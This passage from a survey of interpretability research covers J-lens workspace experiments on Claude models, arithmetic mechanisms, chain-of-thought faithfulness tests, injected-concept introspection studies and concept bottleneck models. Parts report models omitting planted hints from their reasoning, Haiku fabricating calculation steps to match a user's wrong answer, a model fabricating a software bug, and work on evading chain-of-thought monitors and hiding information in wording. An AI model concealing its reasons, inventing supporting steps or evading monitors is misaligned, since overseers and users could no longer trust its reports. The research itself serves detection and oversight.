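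The first experiments tested whether the J-space determines what the model reports. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was high on the J-lens list just before the model answered "Soccer". When they swapped soccer for rugby, the model answered "Rugby". Across fourteen categories, such as countries and animals, the swapped-in word was among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time.

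This is partly a result of the method, because the lens picks directions for their effect on the model's words. The researchers therefore represented each concept in another way, by recording the activation just before the model responded to a request such as "Tell me about soccer" and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. They split the result into its J-space part, which held only 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder. With changes of equal size, swapping the J-space part put the new word in the top five 59% of the time, compared with 5% for the remainder.

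Even this comparison somewhat favours the J-space, because whatever remains after removing the directions that most affect a model's words is bound to affect those words less. Still, the remainder has surprisingly little effect, given that it contains over 90% of the variance. Experiments in which the model never says the concept are a better test of whether the J-space has a wider role.

### Steps that the model never says

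For the question "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the question nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant", the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this with 50 two-step questions, and the top answer fitted the new concept 54% of the time on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

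The "spider" direction might contain a little of "8", and the "ant" direction a little of "6", in which case the swap would change the answer without any two-step reasoning. To test this, the researchers also swapped the answers in different layers. If the first swap worked only because it included part of the answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. Swapping the intermediate concept worked about 17% earlier in the network, so the model seems to use that concept before it has the answer.

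They also built a second representation of each intermediate concept by averaging activations over prompts that implied the concept in different ways and asked different things about it. On 90 questions, swapping the J-space part of this average changed the answer as intended 61% of the time. Swapping the rest worked 28% of the time, but only 6% when they held the J-space part at its original value. So most of the effect of swapping the rest came from later layers turning it back into something in the J-space. This is better evidence than the naming experiment, since the model never says "spider".

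Longer calculations gave similar results. Given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Opus 4.5 answers 49. The number 21 reached the top of the J-lens list about 71% of the way through the network, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers. In separate interventions, the same depths mattered for the answer. A person would report those numbers in that order. The small networks that do clock arithmetic, by contrast, never compute the 14 in 8 + 6. But the lens shows only the result of each step, so the model could get from 4 and 17 to 21 by a method that no person would describe.

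The model can also hold a concept in the J-space while doing something unrelated. The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, and "orange" came top of the list partway through the word "crookedly". When they told it to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared and then "seven". This may be weaker evidence of deliberate control than it seems, because mentioning a concept in the prompt worked almost as well as an instruction to focus on it. The concept also appeared on the list about as often when the model was told not to think about it as when the prompt only mentioned it.

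### One word, several uses

Hugging Face's tutorial separates evidence that a representation has a causal role from evidence that the model uses the same representation in different contexts. For the second kind of evidence, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model several prompts about France, such as "the capital of France is" and "most people in France speak", and made the same swap each time, from the model's concept of France to its concept of China. The model then gave China's capital, language and continent. A direct link from France to Paris could not explain all of these changes.

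They tested sixteen such relations, four each for countries, months, animals and numbers. The right new answer came first in 76 of 192 swaps, or 101 when they doubled the strength. 42 of the 48 country swaps worked, but none of the 48 number swaps did. Swaps mostly failed where the original concept had been weak in the J-space. Either the model handles small numbers elsewhere, or its representations of them don't line up with the words for them. The experiment supports a shared, reusable representation for countries, but not yet for concepts in general.

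The model's weights give some further support. In the middle layers, the next layer's neurons amplified J-lens directions about ten times as much as random directions. A small group of attention heads also seemed to specialize in copying J-space content from one token to later ones. When the researchers disabled these heads, J-space content changed considerably, but the model's most likely next word changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% when they disabled other heads.

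### What the model does without it

Gurnee and colleagues next looked for tasks that don't depend on the J-space. They showed Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and could still detect a French sentence inserted in the Spanish text. The results were similar across eight passages.

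"Spanish" was on the J-lens list about equally often in all these tasks, including those where swapping it had no effect. So a word can be on the list without the model using it for the task.

A model can also use information that is missing from the list. When Sonnet 4.5 continues text with lines of a fixed width, it has to track how many characters each line has, but no numbers appear in the J-lens. Numbers do appear if someone asks for the line length. Swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties then changed one answer from 46 to 65, and it changed the answer from F to S when the model was asked only for the number's first letter. The same swap had no effect on where the model broke lines.

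In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens directions at each token across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. With the widest range, accuracy on the two-step questions fell almost to zero. Scores for judging sentiment, finding answers in a text and answering multiple-choice questions hardly changed. Scores for translation, analogies, decoding simple ciphers and writing sonnets fell well below those of an intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Scores on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its reasoning, presumably because it could read the intermediate results in its own text.

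The researchers summarize this as a division between flexible and automatic processing. This fits most of the results, but it is hard to tell in advance which kind of processing a task will involve. The researchers count one-step factual recall as automatic, yet performance on TriviaQA also fell below Haiku's. When a sentence mentioned croissants and the Louvre, removing "France" from early J-space layers barely affected the model's ability to name the country, but made it about five times as likely to fail when asked for a different country. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that one could define a task as automatic for a model if it doesn't need the J-space, but the claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space would then be true by definition. They acknowledge that they can't predict which tasks need it.

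### How closely this resembles a workspace in the brain

Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the neural version of global workspace theory, call the J-space a landmark for consciousness research. They point to its limited capacity, its many uses and its separation from routine processing. They also note that the J-lens scores are "spiky", with a few words far above the rest, as they would expect if a continuous system were imitating discrete symbols. That would fit the view of McCoy and colleagues that networks only approximate symbol systems.

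Their first doubt was whether anything like ignition happens. They suggested varying the strength of the model's inputs to see whether representations switched on abruptly. The Anthropic team later ran a similar test, blending the input vectors for two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the activation moved smoothly from one country to the other as the blend changed, but from about 38% of the way through the network, it jumped. The J-lens also begins to give meaningful words at that depth. Since the team measured the jump without the lens, the boundary is probably not just an artifact of the method. But a little later in the network, activations outside the J-space switched nearly as abruptly, so abrupt switching is not unique to the supposed workspace.

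Another doubt was about capacity, since 25 concepts is many more than the three or four items that people usually hold in working memory. The tests with lists of words largely resolved this doubt by showing that the 25 words represent far fewer ideas. Holding two things at once also caused interference in some cases. When the model had to concentrate on a concept while doing mental arithmetic, the answer reached the top five words in 72% of trials, compared with 95% when it did only the arithmetic. Two simple concepts interfered much less. Dehaene and Naccache say it remains unclear whether these limits resemble human ones.

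Other differences are harder to remove. Activity in the brain's workspace circulates in loops, while a transformer passes information through its layers only once for each token. The transformer can write a word and read it back, and its many layers can do some of what a loop does, but it is inactive between inputs. Dehaene and Naccache also expect the brain to have specialized workspace cells, whereas the J-space uses the same neurons as the rest of the model's processing. They conclude that the model approximates the functional architecture of conscious processing, but they urge caution about comparing it with a human mind, partly because it has no body and no lasting memory of its own experiences.

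### Trying the lens on other models

Anthropic invited an outside researcher to assess the work before publication. The result, *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, accepts that models have some sort of working memory for intermediate results and that the J-lens gives useful access to it. The reviewer takes no strong position on the comparison with the brain. The review includes a replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, with a lens averaged over only 25 prompts. (Gurnee and colleagues had found that even ten were enough to beat the older lenses.)

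The replication on Qwen reproduced two results well, the English intermediates in questions written in other languages and the correct spelling of misspelled words. Swapping the item the model was going to name had a weak effect in the expected direction. The experiments on planned rhymes and arithmetic failed, and the reviewer thinks this could be due to mistakes in the replication or to Qwen being a weaker model.

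The result for two-step questions is more worrying. Swapping the intermediate concept worked in Qwen, but swapping the answer always worked better. When asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might represent a general "Frenchness" and add a separate signal for "capital city", instead of going from champagne to France and then to Paris. Swapping France for China would then change the answer by changing Frenchness, even though the model never took the intermediate step. The Qwen tests don't count against this explanation, but the Claude tests do, because swapping the intermediate concept worked better than swapping the answer in Claude's middle layers. The reviewer suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy, and still considers the core claims replicated. That may be right, but the most important experiment on reasoning still has no clear confirmation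 outside Anthropic's models.

Qwen's vocabulary includes single tokens for whole Chinese phrases, and the reviewer's group found that tokens meaning "what does it mean" often appeared on puns, crossword clues and other ambiguous text. When they pushed activations away from the directions for these tokens, the model tended to miss the joke. When told "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", for example, it praised the nutritional value of eggs. If this preliminary finding holds, the J-lens can sometimes show what a model is about to do, as well as the concepts it is working with. But removing the directions had little effect, and a strong push can disrupt a model in other ways.

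Another replication, *J-Lens*, found that in GPT-2 the logit lens ranked the correct answer higher than the J-lens did in all eleven layers tested. Using 150 passages instead of 30 made almost no difference. The J-lens ranked the correct answer 11,184th in the first layer and reached single figures only in the last. On its own, this doesn't contradict the original study, which also found the J-lens worse at predicting a model's next word. GPT-2 is also far smaller than Claude, and Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether small models have a J-space that works in the same way. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the J-lens will work on every model.

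A reader of the review tested whether the lens could detect when a small Qwen model was silently following a hint. The lens scored 0.746, against 0.690 for a method that just counts words in the transcript. The lead was too small to meet the standard the reader had set in advance. But the lens didn't find signs of concealment in control examples where there was nothing to hide.

### Correcting the lens

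In roughly the first third of Claude's layers, the J-lens mostly gives nonsense. Gurnee and colleagues were unsure whether those layers contain nothing the model could name or the lens fails to read what is there. *R-lens* shows that the nonsense comes at least partly from the lens, because errors build up as its calculation works backwards through many layers. The R-lens makes small changes to that calculation, such as treating the factor that rescales each vector as a constant, without changing how the model runs.

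In the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the new lens found "Japan" at the word "sushi" in layer 2, while the J-lens didn't find it until layer 14. In another prompt, at the word "Verona", the new lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, while the J-lens ranked it below 1,000th. The new lens found more intermediate concepts than the J-lens on every model tested except the smallest of each type. On nearly all the models, removing the directions it found also reduced accuracy on two-step questions more than removing the J-lens's directions did, which suggests that the models use the extra concepts to answer.

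This weakens the claim that nameable concepts appear only after a third of the network. The workspace as a whole may still start that late, because a concept can be readable in a layer before the model can use it in many ways. The sharp change with blended countries could mark the point where that wider use begins, though nobody seems to have run both tests on the same model.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, corrected the method further with the J++ lens. The original average counts every token position equally, including some that add a lot of noise. The J++ lens sorts activations into clusters, calculates a Jacobian for each and combines them using learned weights, which mostly discard the clusters that give poor results. It also includes the R-lens changes and filters out words that keep appearing for no good reason. They report that it finds intermediate concepts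 more reliably than either earlier lens. But the learned weights and filters depend on some standard for what a good list of words looks like, so it is important to test the resulting directions by intervention as well as by how sensible the words seem.

### What a list of words leaves out

Even with these corrections, the lens can find only single tokens, and many concepts need more than one. "Blackmail" appears as "black", and "photosynthesis" as "phot", which a reader could easily miss. Gurnee and colleagues made a version for about 12,700 common words by averaging the model's activations just before it would output each one. With this version they could swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven in a question about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, which changed the model's answer from Russian to German. But like the tuned lens, this version sometimes jumped ahead to the answer.

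A list of concepts also doesn't show how they are related. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could stand for the thought that spiders have eight legs, or for a question about which animal has eight legs. This is the binding problem again. The formula that McCoy and colleagues fitted to GPT-OSS doesn't help with ideas that the prompt leaves out.

A word on the list also doesn't show the model's attitude toward what the word describes. People who describe their thinking say that they believed something, doubted it, wanted it or were only imagining it. In 2025 the philosopher David Chalmers argued that researchers should aim for what he calls propositional interpretability, describing a system by its attitudes to whole propositions, such as believing that it is hot outside. His more ambitious goal is "thought logging", a running record of all the relevant attitudes a system has. A J-lens readout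 provides much less than that. In Anthropic's safety audits, "fake" was on the list when one model had recognized fabricated search results, and also when another was fabricating a software bug. The researchers could tell the two cases apart only by reading the transcripts.

However, imagining something and believing it can produce different activity in a model. When Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to imagine that some JavaScript code was in Python, "python" rose sharply on the J-lens list. The output of a probe for Python code that excluded the J-space barely changed, although the probe responded strongly to real Python. Comparing the J-lens list with the probe's output might therefore help distinguish what a model is imagining from what it takes the text to be.

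The most ambitious extension in the study, the oracle lens, produces short phrases instead of words. One trained network proposes phrases, and another turns them into directions that together are meant to reconstruct the activation. When a user mentioned taking a dangerous dose of a painkiller, one of the phrases was "this dosage be toxic". This is closer to a proposition than "dosage" and "toxic" listed separately, because it joins a subject to a judgement about it. On average, the phrases explained only 31% of the variance, even after a rescaling that gives all directions similar weight. Because a network writes the phrases, some of the relations in them may also come from that network's model of what people usually say.

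## Comparing a model's account of its reasoning with its internals

The oracle lens uses a second network to describe a model's activations in words. A simpler approach is to ask the model how it reached its answer, or to read the reasoning it writes before answering. Researchers can sometimes check either account against the activations.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had got that, it described the method taught in schools, saying it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

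The attribution graph shows a different method, with two paths. On one path, the model estimates the sum. A feature for adding something near 57 feeds a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds a feature for sums near 92. On the other path, the model works out the last digit. A feature for numbers ending in 9 feeds one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which feeds one for sums ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two paths together give 95. Any estimate between 90 and 100 would give the same answer. The model doesn't have to carry, because the tens digit comes from the estimate.

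Anthropic's researchers tested the paths by suppressing features in the original model. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, the estimate stayed mostly intact and the answer became 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9. When they suppressed the features for the final 9, the answer became 91 rather than the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest, so the effects do not always fit this pattern.

The feature for adding 6 and 9 also works in text that contains no sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps the model predict the year 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the first volume. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. This is good evidence that the label describes what the feature does.

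Haiku's explanation was partly right. The model does use the fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5, but the graph shows no carrying. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text and learned to add separately, so its explanations need not match how it adds. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people's explanations of their choices arise in a similar way.

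The evidence that Haiku uses the two paths is stronger than the evidence that it never carries a digit. The graph covers one sum and leaves part of the computation in error terms, which could include other steps.

### Circles, rules and carrying

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) describe addition in open models in quite different terms. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, they argue that three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters place each number on a kind of helix. The activations grow steadily with the number along one direction and also trace four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The models add by combining angles, like the small networks that do clock arithmetic.

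On the circle that repeats every 10, each step is 36°. This puts 36 at 216° and 59 at 324°, the same places as 6 and 9. The angles add up to 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°, the position of 5. On the circle that repeats every 100, each step is 3.6°:

129.6° + 212.4° = 342°, the position of 95

The first circle gives the last digit exactly. The second gives the whole answer, but neighbouring numbers are so close together on it that a small error would change the result. Haiku similarly combines an exact last digit with a rough size.

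To test the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a model on one sum and inserted the first number of another sum, described only by its position on the helix, which takes nine numbers instead of the thousands in the full activation. In GPT-J, this shifted the model towards the other sum's answer almost as much as inserting the full activation did (7.2 against 8.3 on their scale). A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. But they could not isolate the step in which the model adds the two angles, and the helix for the answer explained less in Llama 3.1 than in the other two models.

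Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, concluded that models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single algorithm. For example, one neuron in Llama 3 is active whenever the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it makes all the answers in that range more likely. Other neurons respond when the first number is even, or when the result leaves a certain remainder when divided by a particular number. Each neuron has a small effect, and for 226 − 68 the combined effect favours 158.

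The researchers found that about 200 neurons per layer were enough for most of the model's arithmetic, and that 91% of these neurons fitted one of the researchers' types of rule. Removing the neurons for one type of rule lowered accuracy on problems where the rule applied by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Accuracy on other problems fell less.

Both studies examined GPT-J and Pythia, so their accounts can't both be complete descriptions of different mechanisms. Part of the disagreement is about wording. The rule "the answer ends in 5" is also a position on the circle that repeats every 10. But circles of this kind cannot describe the features that Anthropic's researchers found in Haiku for sums that begin with particular digits. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) sorts earlier studies into an algorithm camp and a heuristics camp. Researchers in both camps partly chose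 what to look for. Nikankin and colleagues defined the types of rule by hand, and Kantamneni and Tegmark included the circle that repeats every 100 partly because people count in tens.

Haiku's description of carrying might fit some other models better than it fits Haiku. *Addition in Four Movements* cites studies of models with about 7 billion parameters that found separate steps for adding columns and passing on carries. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found largely separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds. When an intervention on the units should have carried a 1 into the tens, the results suggested that the model handles carries somewhere outside these groups. Whether a model carries may depend largely on how numbers are split into tokens. A model that receives "36" as a single token has less need to work digit by digit than one that receives "3" and then "6".

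*Arithmetic in the Wild* describes a case where the familiar explanation is closer to the truth. Asked which month is six months after August, a person might count August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and subtract 12 to get February. Llama 3.1 also computes the 14, which the small clock networks never do. When the researchers moved the relevant part of its activations from the month question into an ordinary sum, the model answered 14. This procedure also recovered the right total for 63% of the month questions the model got wrong, such as 30 for twenty months after October. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to turn the total into a month.

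However, the model reaches 14 in a way that nobody would report. Just 28 neurons in one layer do much of the adding, in groups whose activity repeats every 2, 5, 10 or more numbers. Setting these neurons to zero cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. "I added 8 and 6 and got 14" would be a faithful account of the main step, but it would not explain how the model added the two numbers.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

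A chain of thought, the text a model writes before its answer, gives more detail than Haiku's short explanation. To check such text without looking inside the model, researchers plant a cause that they know about. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, for example that a Stanford professor favours it. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its reasoning admits that the hint played a part:

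admission rate = switches where the reasoning admits using the hint ÷ all switches to the hinted option

The first results for reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought, appeared in 2025. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* reported a rate of 59% for DeepSeek-R1 and 7% for a DeepSeek model without this training. Later that year, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested six kinds of hint and found rates of 39% for DeepSeek-R1 and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

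Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 open models, using 498 questions and hints adapted from Chen's six kinds. The models switched to the hinted option 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second system first searched for telltale phrases, then sent unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

| Model | Developer | Admission rate, Claude judge | Admission rate, phrase search and panel |
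|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | DeepSeek | 90% | 98% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | OpenAI | 85% | 95% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | AI2 | 81% | 72% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | StepFun | 75% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 75% | 95% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | MiniMax | 73% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Alibaba | 68% | 99% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | Baidu | 63% | 75% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | NVIDIA | 61% | 67% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | AI2 | 57% | 80% |
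| QwQ-32B | Alibaba | 56% | 67% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | ByteDance | 40% | 37% |

The choice of judge changes the ranking as well as the rates. Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh under one judge and first under the other. For hints about the professor, the two judges gave overall admission rates of 53.9% and 97.3%. They probably differ on what counts as an admission. A model might write that the professor favours C, say it will check, and then give reasons for C. A search for the word "professor" would count this as an admission, but a judge that checks whether the reasoning depends on the hint might not.

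Published rates at which DeepSeek-R1 admits using a hint are 39%, 59% and 75%. Young attributes the gap between his figure and Chen's to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a looser standard for admission. The absolute rates therefore mean little outside their own experiment, and comparisons within an experiment are more useful. By the Claude judge's count, models admitted using a stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, but admitted following an answer they had supposedly given earlier only 35.5% of the time. Larger models did not consistently admit using hints more often than smaller ones.

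What a reader learns also depends on whether she sees the model's reasoning or only its final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched both for words related to the hint in 10,506 cases where a hint had changed the answer. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the final answer didn't, so someone who read only the final answer would have missed it. In 0.5%, only the final answer mentioned the hint.

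Hint experiments can show that a chain of thought leaves out a real cause. They are less informative about causes that the experimenters didn't plant. A model whose chain of thought usually mentions the hints it used may still omit a bias it picked up in training. If a model's answers vary between runs, it may also switch to the hinted option by chance, and running each prompt once can't rule this out.

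Leaving out a cause is also different from giving a false one. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without naming the hint. For example, if the professor's opinion leads a model to write three arguments for C, and the model then chooses C because of those arguments, the text is incomplete but still helped produce the answer.

Researchers have to examine a model's internals to find out where its written steps came from. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to evaluate an expression that involved multiplying the cosine of a large number by 5, and told it that they had worked it out by hand and got 4. Haiku could not calculate the cosine, but it wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that 5 × 0.8 = 4. The attribution graph showed that it had got 0.8 by working backwards from the user's 4, so the written steps only appeared to confirm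 the user's answer.

### Drawing written reasoning as a graph

Newell and Simon turned people's spoken reasoning into graphs. In *Thought Anchors* (2025), Paul Bogdan and colleagues did something similar with a model's written reasoning. Each sentence is a node, and experiments on the model determine the edges.

Researchers have measured the importance of a sentence in a model's written reasoning by resampling. They take the reasoning up to that sentence and let the model continue many times, with and without it. If 80 of 100 continuations reach the right answer when the sentence stays, but only 30 do when the model writes something with a different meaning in its place, the sentence clearly mattered. An older method stops the model partway and forces it to answer at once, which can overstate the importance of late sentences. Resampling lets the model finish its reasoning, so it can also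 show the effect of an early decision that helps only later.

In one example, the model had to say how many binary digits it takes to write the base-16 number 66666. It first reasoned that five digits at four bits each make 20 bits. Then it decided to convert the number to decimal, got 419,430, and found that this needs only 19 bits. The first count was wrong because it included a leading zero. Resampling identified the sentence where the model decided to convert as a turning point, although that sentence contains no calculation. Across many problems, sentences expressing plans or doubts tended to matter more than sentences carrying out calculations.

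The researchers blocked the model's attention to one sentence at a time and measured how much this changed its predictions for each later sentence. They used these measurements to draw the edges of a graph showing which sentences the model uses when it writes others.

These experiments show that the model uses its own text, which a hint experiment cannot show, but they don't show that it uses a sentence for the reason a reader would assume. "Let me check this another way" might help because the model then checks, or because such phrases tend to come before corrected answers in its training data. A low score could mean that the sentence plays no part in the reasoning, or that it states something the model had already worked out and would soon have written anyway. Because each node is a whole sentence, the graph also doesn't show how the model computed 419,430.

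### Tasks that are too hard to do silently

In most hint experiments, the model can copy the professor's answer without writing about the hint. But a transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can take before it has to write something. When a calculation needs more steps than that, the model has to write intermediate results into the text and read them back.

Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind develop this argument in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), which distinguishes text that rationalizes an answer from text that the model needs to compute one. When they made the model work out what a hint implied before using it, its use of the hint became much easier to see in its written reasoning. This fits the J-lens finding that Claude depended less on its J-space for mathematics problems when it could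 write out its working.

The best reason to take a chain of thought seriously is that the model may need the written steps to reach its answer, but this applies only to steps it can't do without writing them down. Haiku can add 36 and 59 without writing anything, so "36 + 59 = 95" in the middle of a long proof would be a real step that doesn't show how the model did the sum. Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning short or added mistakes to it in Claude models, and found that the effect on the answer varied a great deal from task to task. A more capable model may also be able to skip writing steps that an older one had to write down. Even when a model needs the text, people may not be able to read everything it encodes, since Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt showed that models can hide information in ordinary-looking wording.

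### Asking a model about a planted concept

Hint experiments plant a cause in the prompt, where the model can read it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (October 2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic instead planted the cause directly in the activations. He represented a word such as "bread" by a difference between activations, as Gurnee and colleagues later did for "soccer". He added that difference to a Claude model's activations while asking the model whether it noticed an injected thought and what the thought was about.

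Injecting a concept into a model can change the word it outputs, as in the swap of soccer for rugby, but this alone doesn't show introspection, because the injection may simply make the word more likely. Lindsey therefore required the model to name the concept correctly and to report the injection before mentioning the concept, so that it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own output.

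Claude Opus 4.1, the best model, correctly reported the injection in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength, and missed or misreported it in the rest. These successes are hard to explain as guesswork, because none of the production models reported an injection in 100 trials without one, and injections didn't make the model more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no.

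Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment in March 2026 on two large open models, with 821 concepts instead of 50. They counted detecting an injection and naming it separately:

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Detected an injection, best layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Named the right concept, best layer | 13.9% | 12.9% |
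| False alarms without an injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |

These percentages leave out garbled and irrelevant responses, which strong injections often cause. The control groups are also small. If Qwen's true false-alarm rate were 10%, there would still be about a 4% chance of seeing no false alarms in 30 trials.

About three-quarters of Qwen's wrong answers were "apple". If it had partial access to the concept, its wrong answers should have been related to the right one, but they weren't. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something unusual has happened but can't identify what, so they guess.

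Two further experiments support this. When the injection stopped before Qwen began to reply, Qwen detected injections about as often as before but named the right concept much less often, especially when the injection was in later layers. Correct names also came later in the reply than wrong ones, up to about 43 words in, compared with about 12. This suggests that the continuing injection gradually pushed the model towards the right word. If so, in some of the original experiment's successes, the model may have really detected the injection, while the continuing injection supplied the name. The replication used different models, so it can't establish how Opus 4.1 succeeded.

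The replication also weakens the evidence for detection. During an injection, the researchers asked Qwen whether a *different* model had received one. For injections at many layers, it answered yes as often as it did about itself. At the other layers, it sometimes agreed to absurd suggestions, and in one setting it said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. Its yes rate for injected thoughts at those layers was higher than for any of these questions, so a tendency to say yes doesn't fully explain the result, but the 53.9% can't all be introspection.

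An injection is also artificial, and much stronger and stranger than most of what happens in a network, so a model might notice one and still be unable to report its ordinary processing. Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to an everyday case. He put an irrelevant word, such as "bread", into Opus 4.1's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called it an accident. But if he had also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the reply, the model was more likely to say that it had meant the word, and it made up a reason for having thought of bread. Injecting the concept afterwards did not have a similar effect. The model was therefore relying on its earlier activations to judge whether the word was its own, which is a limited kind of introspection.

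## Training models to have legible internals

The methods described so far all study whatever structure training produced in a finished network. Some researchers instead try to make that structure readable by restricting the network's design or changing how it is trained. They still rely on training because nobody knows how to write a program that does what a language model does, and compiled networks are readable only because someone wrote the program first.

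### Deciding from named concepts alone

Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, divided a network into two parts. The first part, g, takes an input such as an X-ray and gives a score to each concept on a list that people have chosen, such as "bone spurs". The second part, f, predicts how severe the patient's arthritis is from those scores and nothing else:

prediction = f(g(X-ray))

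Suppose the list has two concepts, "bone spurs" and "narrowed joint", and f doubles the first score and adds the second. For an X-ray with scores of 0.9 and 0.2, the predicted severity is 2 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 2. A doctor who can see that there are no bone spurs can set the first score to 0, and the prediction falls to 0.2. In an ordinary network, she would first have to find which activations represent bone spurs.

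There are several ways to train the two parts. In independent training, f learns from the true concept labels. In sequential training, g learns first and f then learns from g's scores, mistakes included. In joint training, both parts learn together by minimizing

error in the prediction + λ × error in the concepts

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. Koh and colleagues found that all three versions made about as many errors as ordinary networks on the same tasks.

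The main drawback in these tests was therefore labelling, because someone has to mark every concept on every training image. Later versions avoid this. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes one in which a language model proposes the concepts and g learns to imitate the scores of CLIP, a network that measures how well a piece of text fits an image. The name "bone spurs" is then only as reliable as CLIP's scores.

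### How concept scores carry extra information

A more serious problem is leakage, in which the scores carry information that their names don't suggest. Suppose that two patients both have bone spurs, and that g gives one a score of 0.90 and the other 0.95. Anyone reading the scores would say "bone spurs" for both. But g may have learned to add the extra 0.05 whenever something else in the image points to severe arthritis, and f may have learned this rule:

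severity = 1 + 20 × (score − 0.90)

The first patient then gets a severity of 1 and the second gets 2. If a doctor confirms the bone spurs by setting the score to 1, the prediction jumps to 3, although she has added no new information.

Joint training rewards this arrangement. A common measure of concept error is the negative natural logarithm of the score given to the right answer, which is 0.105 for a score of 0.90 and 0.051 for 0.95. Using the lower score as a signal therefore adds only 0.054 times λ to the training loss, which better predictions can easily offset.

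*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tests for leakage using data in which the true concepts don't help predict the target. If f used only the named concepts, it could do no better than guessing, but its accuracy was high. Likewise, on ordinary data, if a network predicts better from its own concept scores than anyone could from perfectly accurate concept labels, the extra accuracy must come from something other than the concepts.

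The remedies listed in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* include training the parts separately and allowing only yes-or-no concepts. With yes-or-no concepts, 0.90 and 0.95 both become 1, so the difference between them can no longer carry information. But if the list of concepts leaves out something that matters, predictions will get worse because the missing information can't get through. Yes-or-no concepts also discard some legitimate information. A score of 0.5 may mean that the X-ray is blurred, and *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* includes a case where one class can be detected only from how uncertain the concept predictions are.

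Even with no leakage, only the last step is readable. The first part of the model is an ordinary network, and the scores don't show how it recognized the bone spurs. For the question about the animal that spins webs, a bottleneck could guarantee that the number of legs depends only on which animal the network has identified. We would then know that the network goes through "spider", but only because its designers required it to in advance. Someone would have to choose the intermediate concepts for every kind of question, which is hopeless for a general language model unless the list is very long.

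### A language model with a concept module

Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, has tried a very long list. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, described a "concept module" that sits between a transformer's last layer and its output. It converts the last layer's vector into an activation between 0 and 1 for each concept. Each concept also has a vector of its own. The module multiplies each concept's vector by its activation, adds up the results, and passes only this sum to the output. A concept's effect on a word's score is therefore exact:

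contribution = activation × (concept's vector · word's vector)

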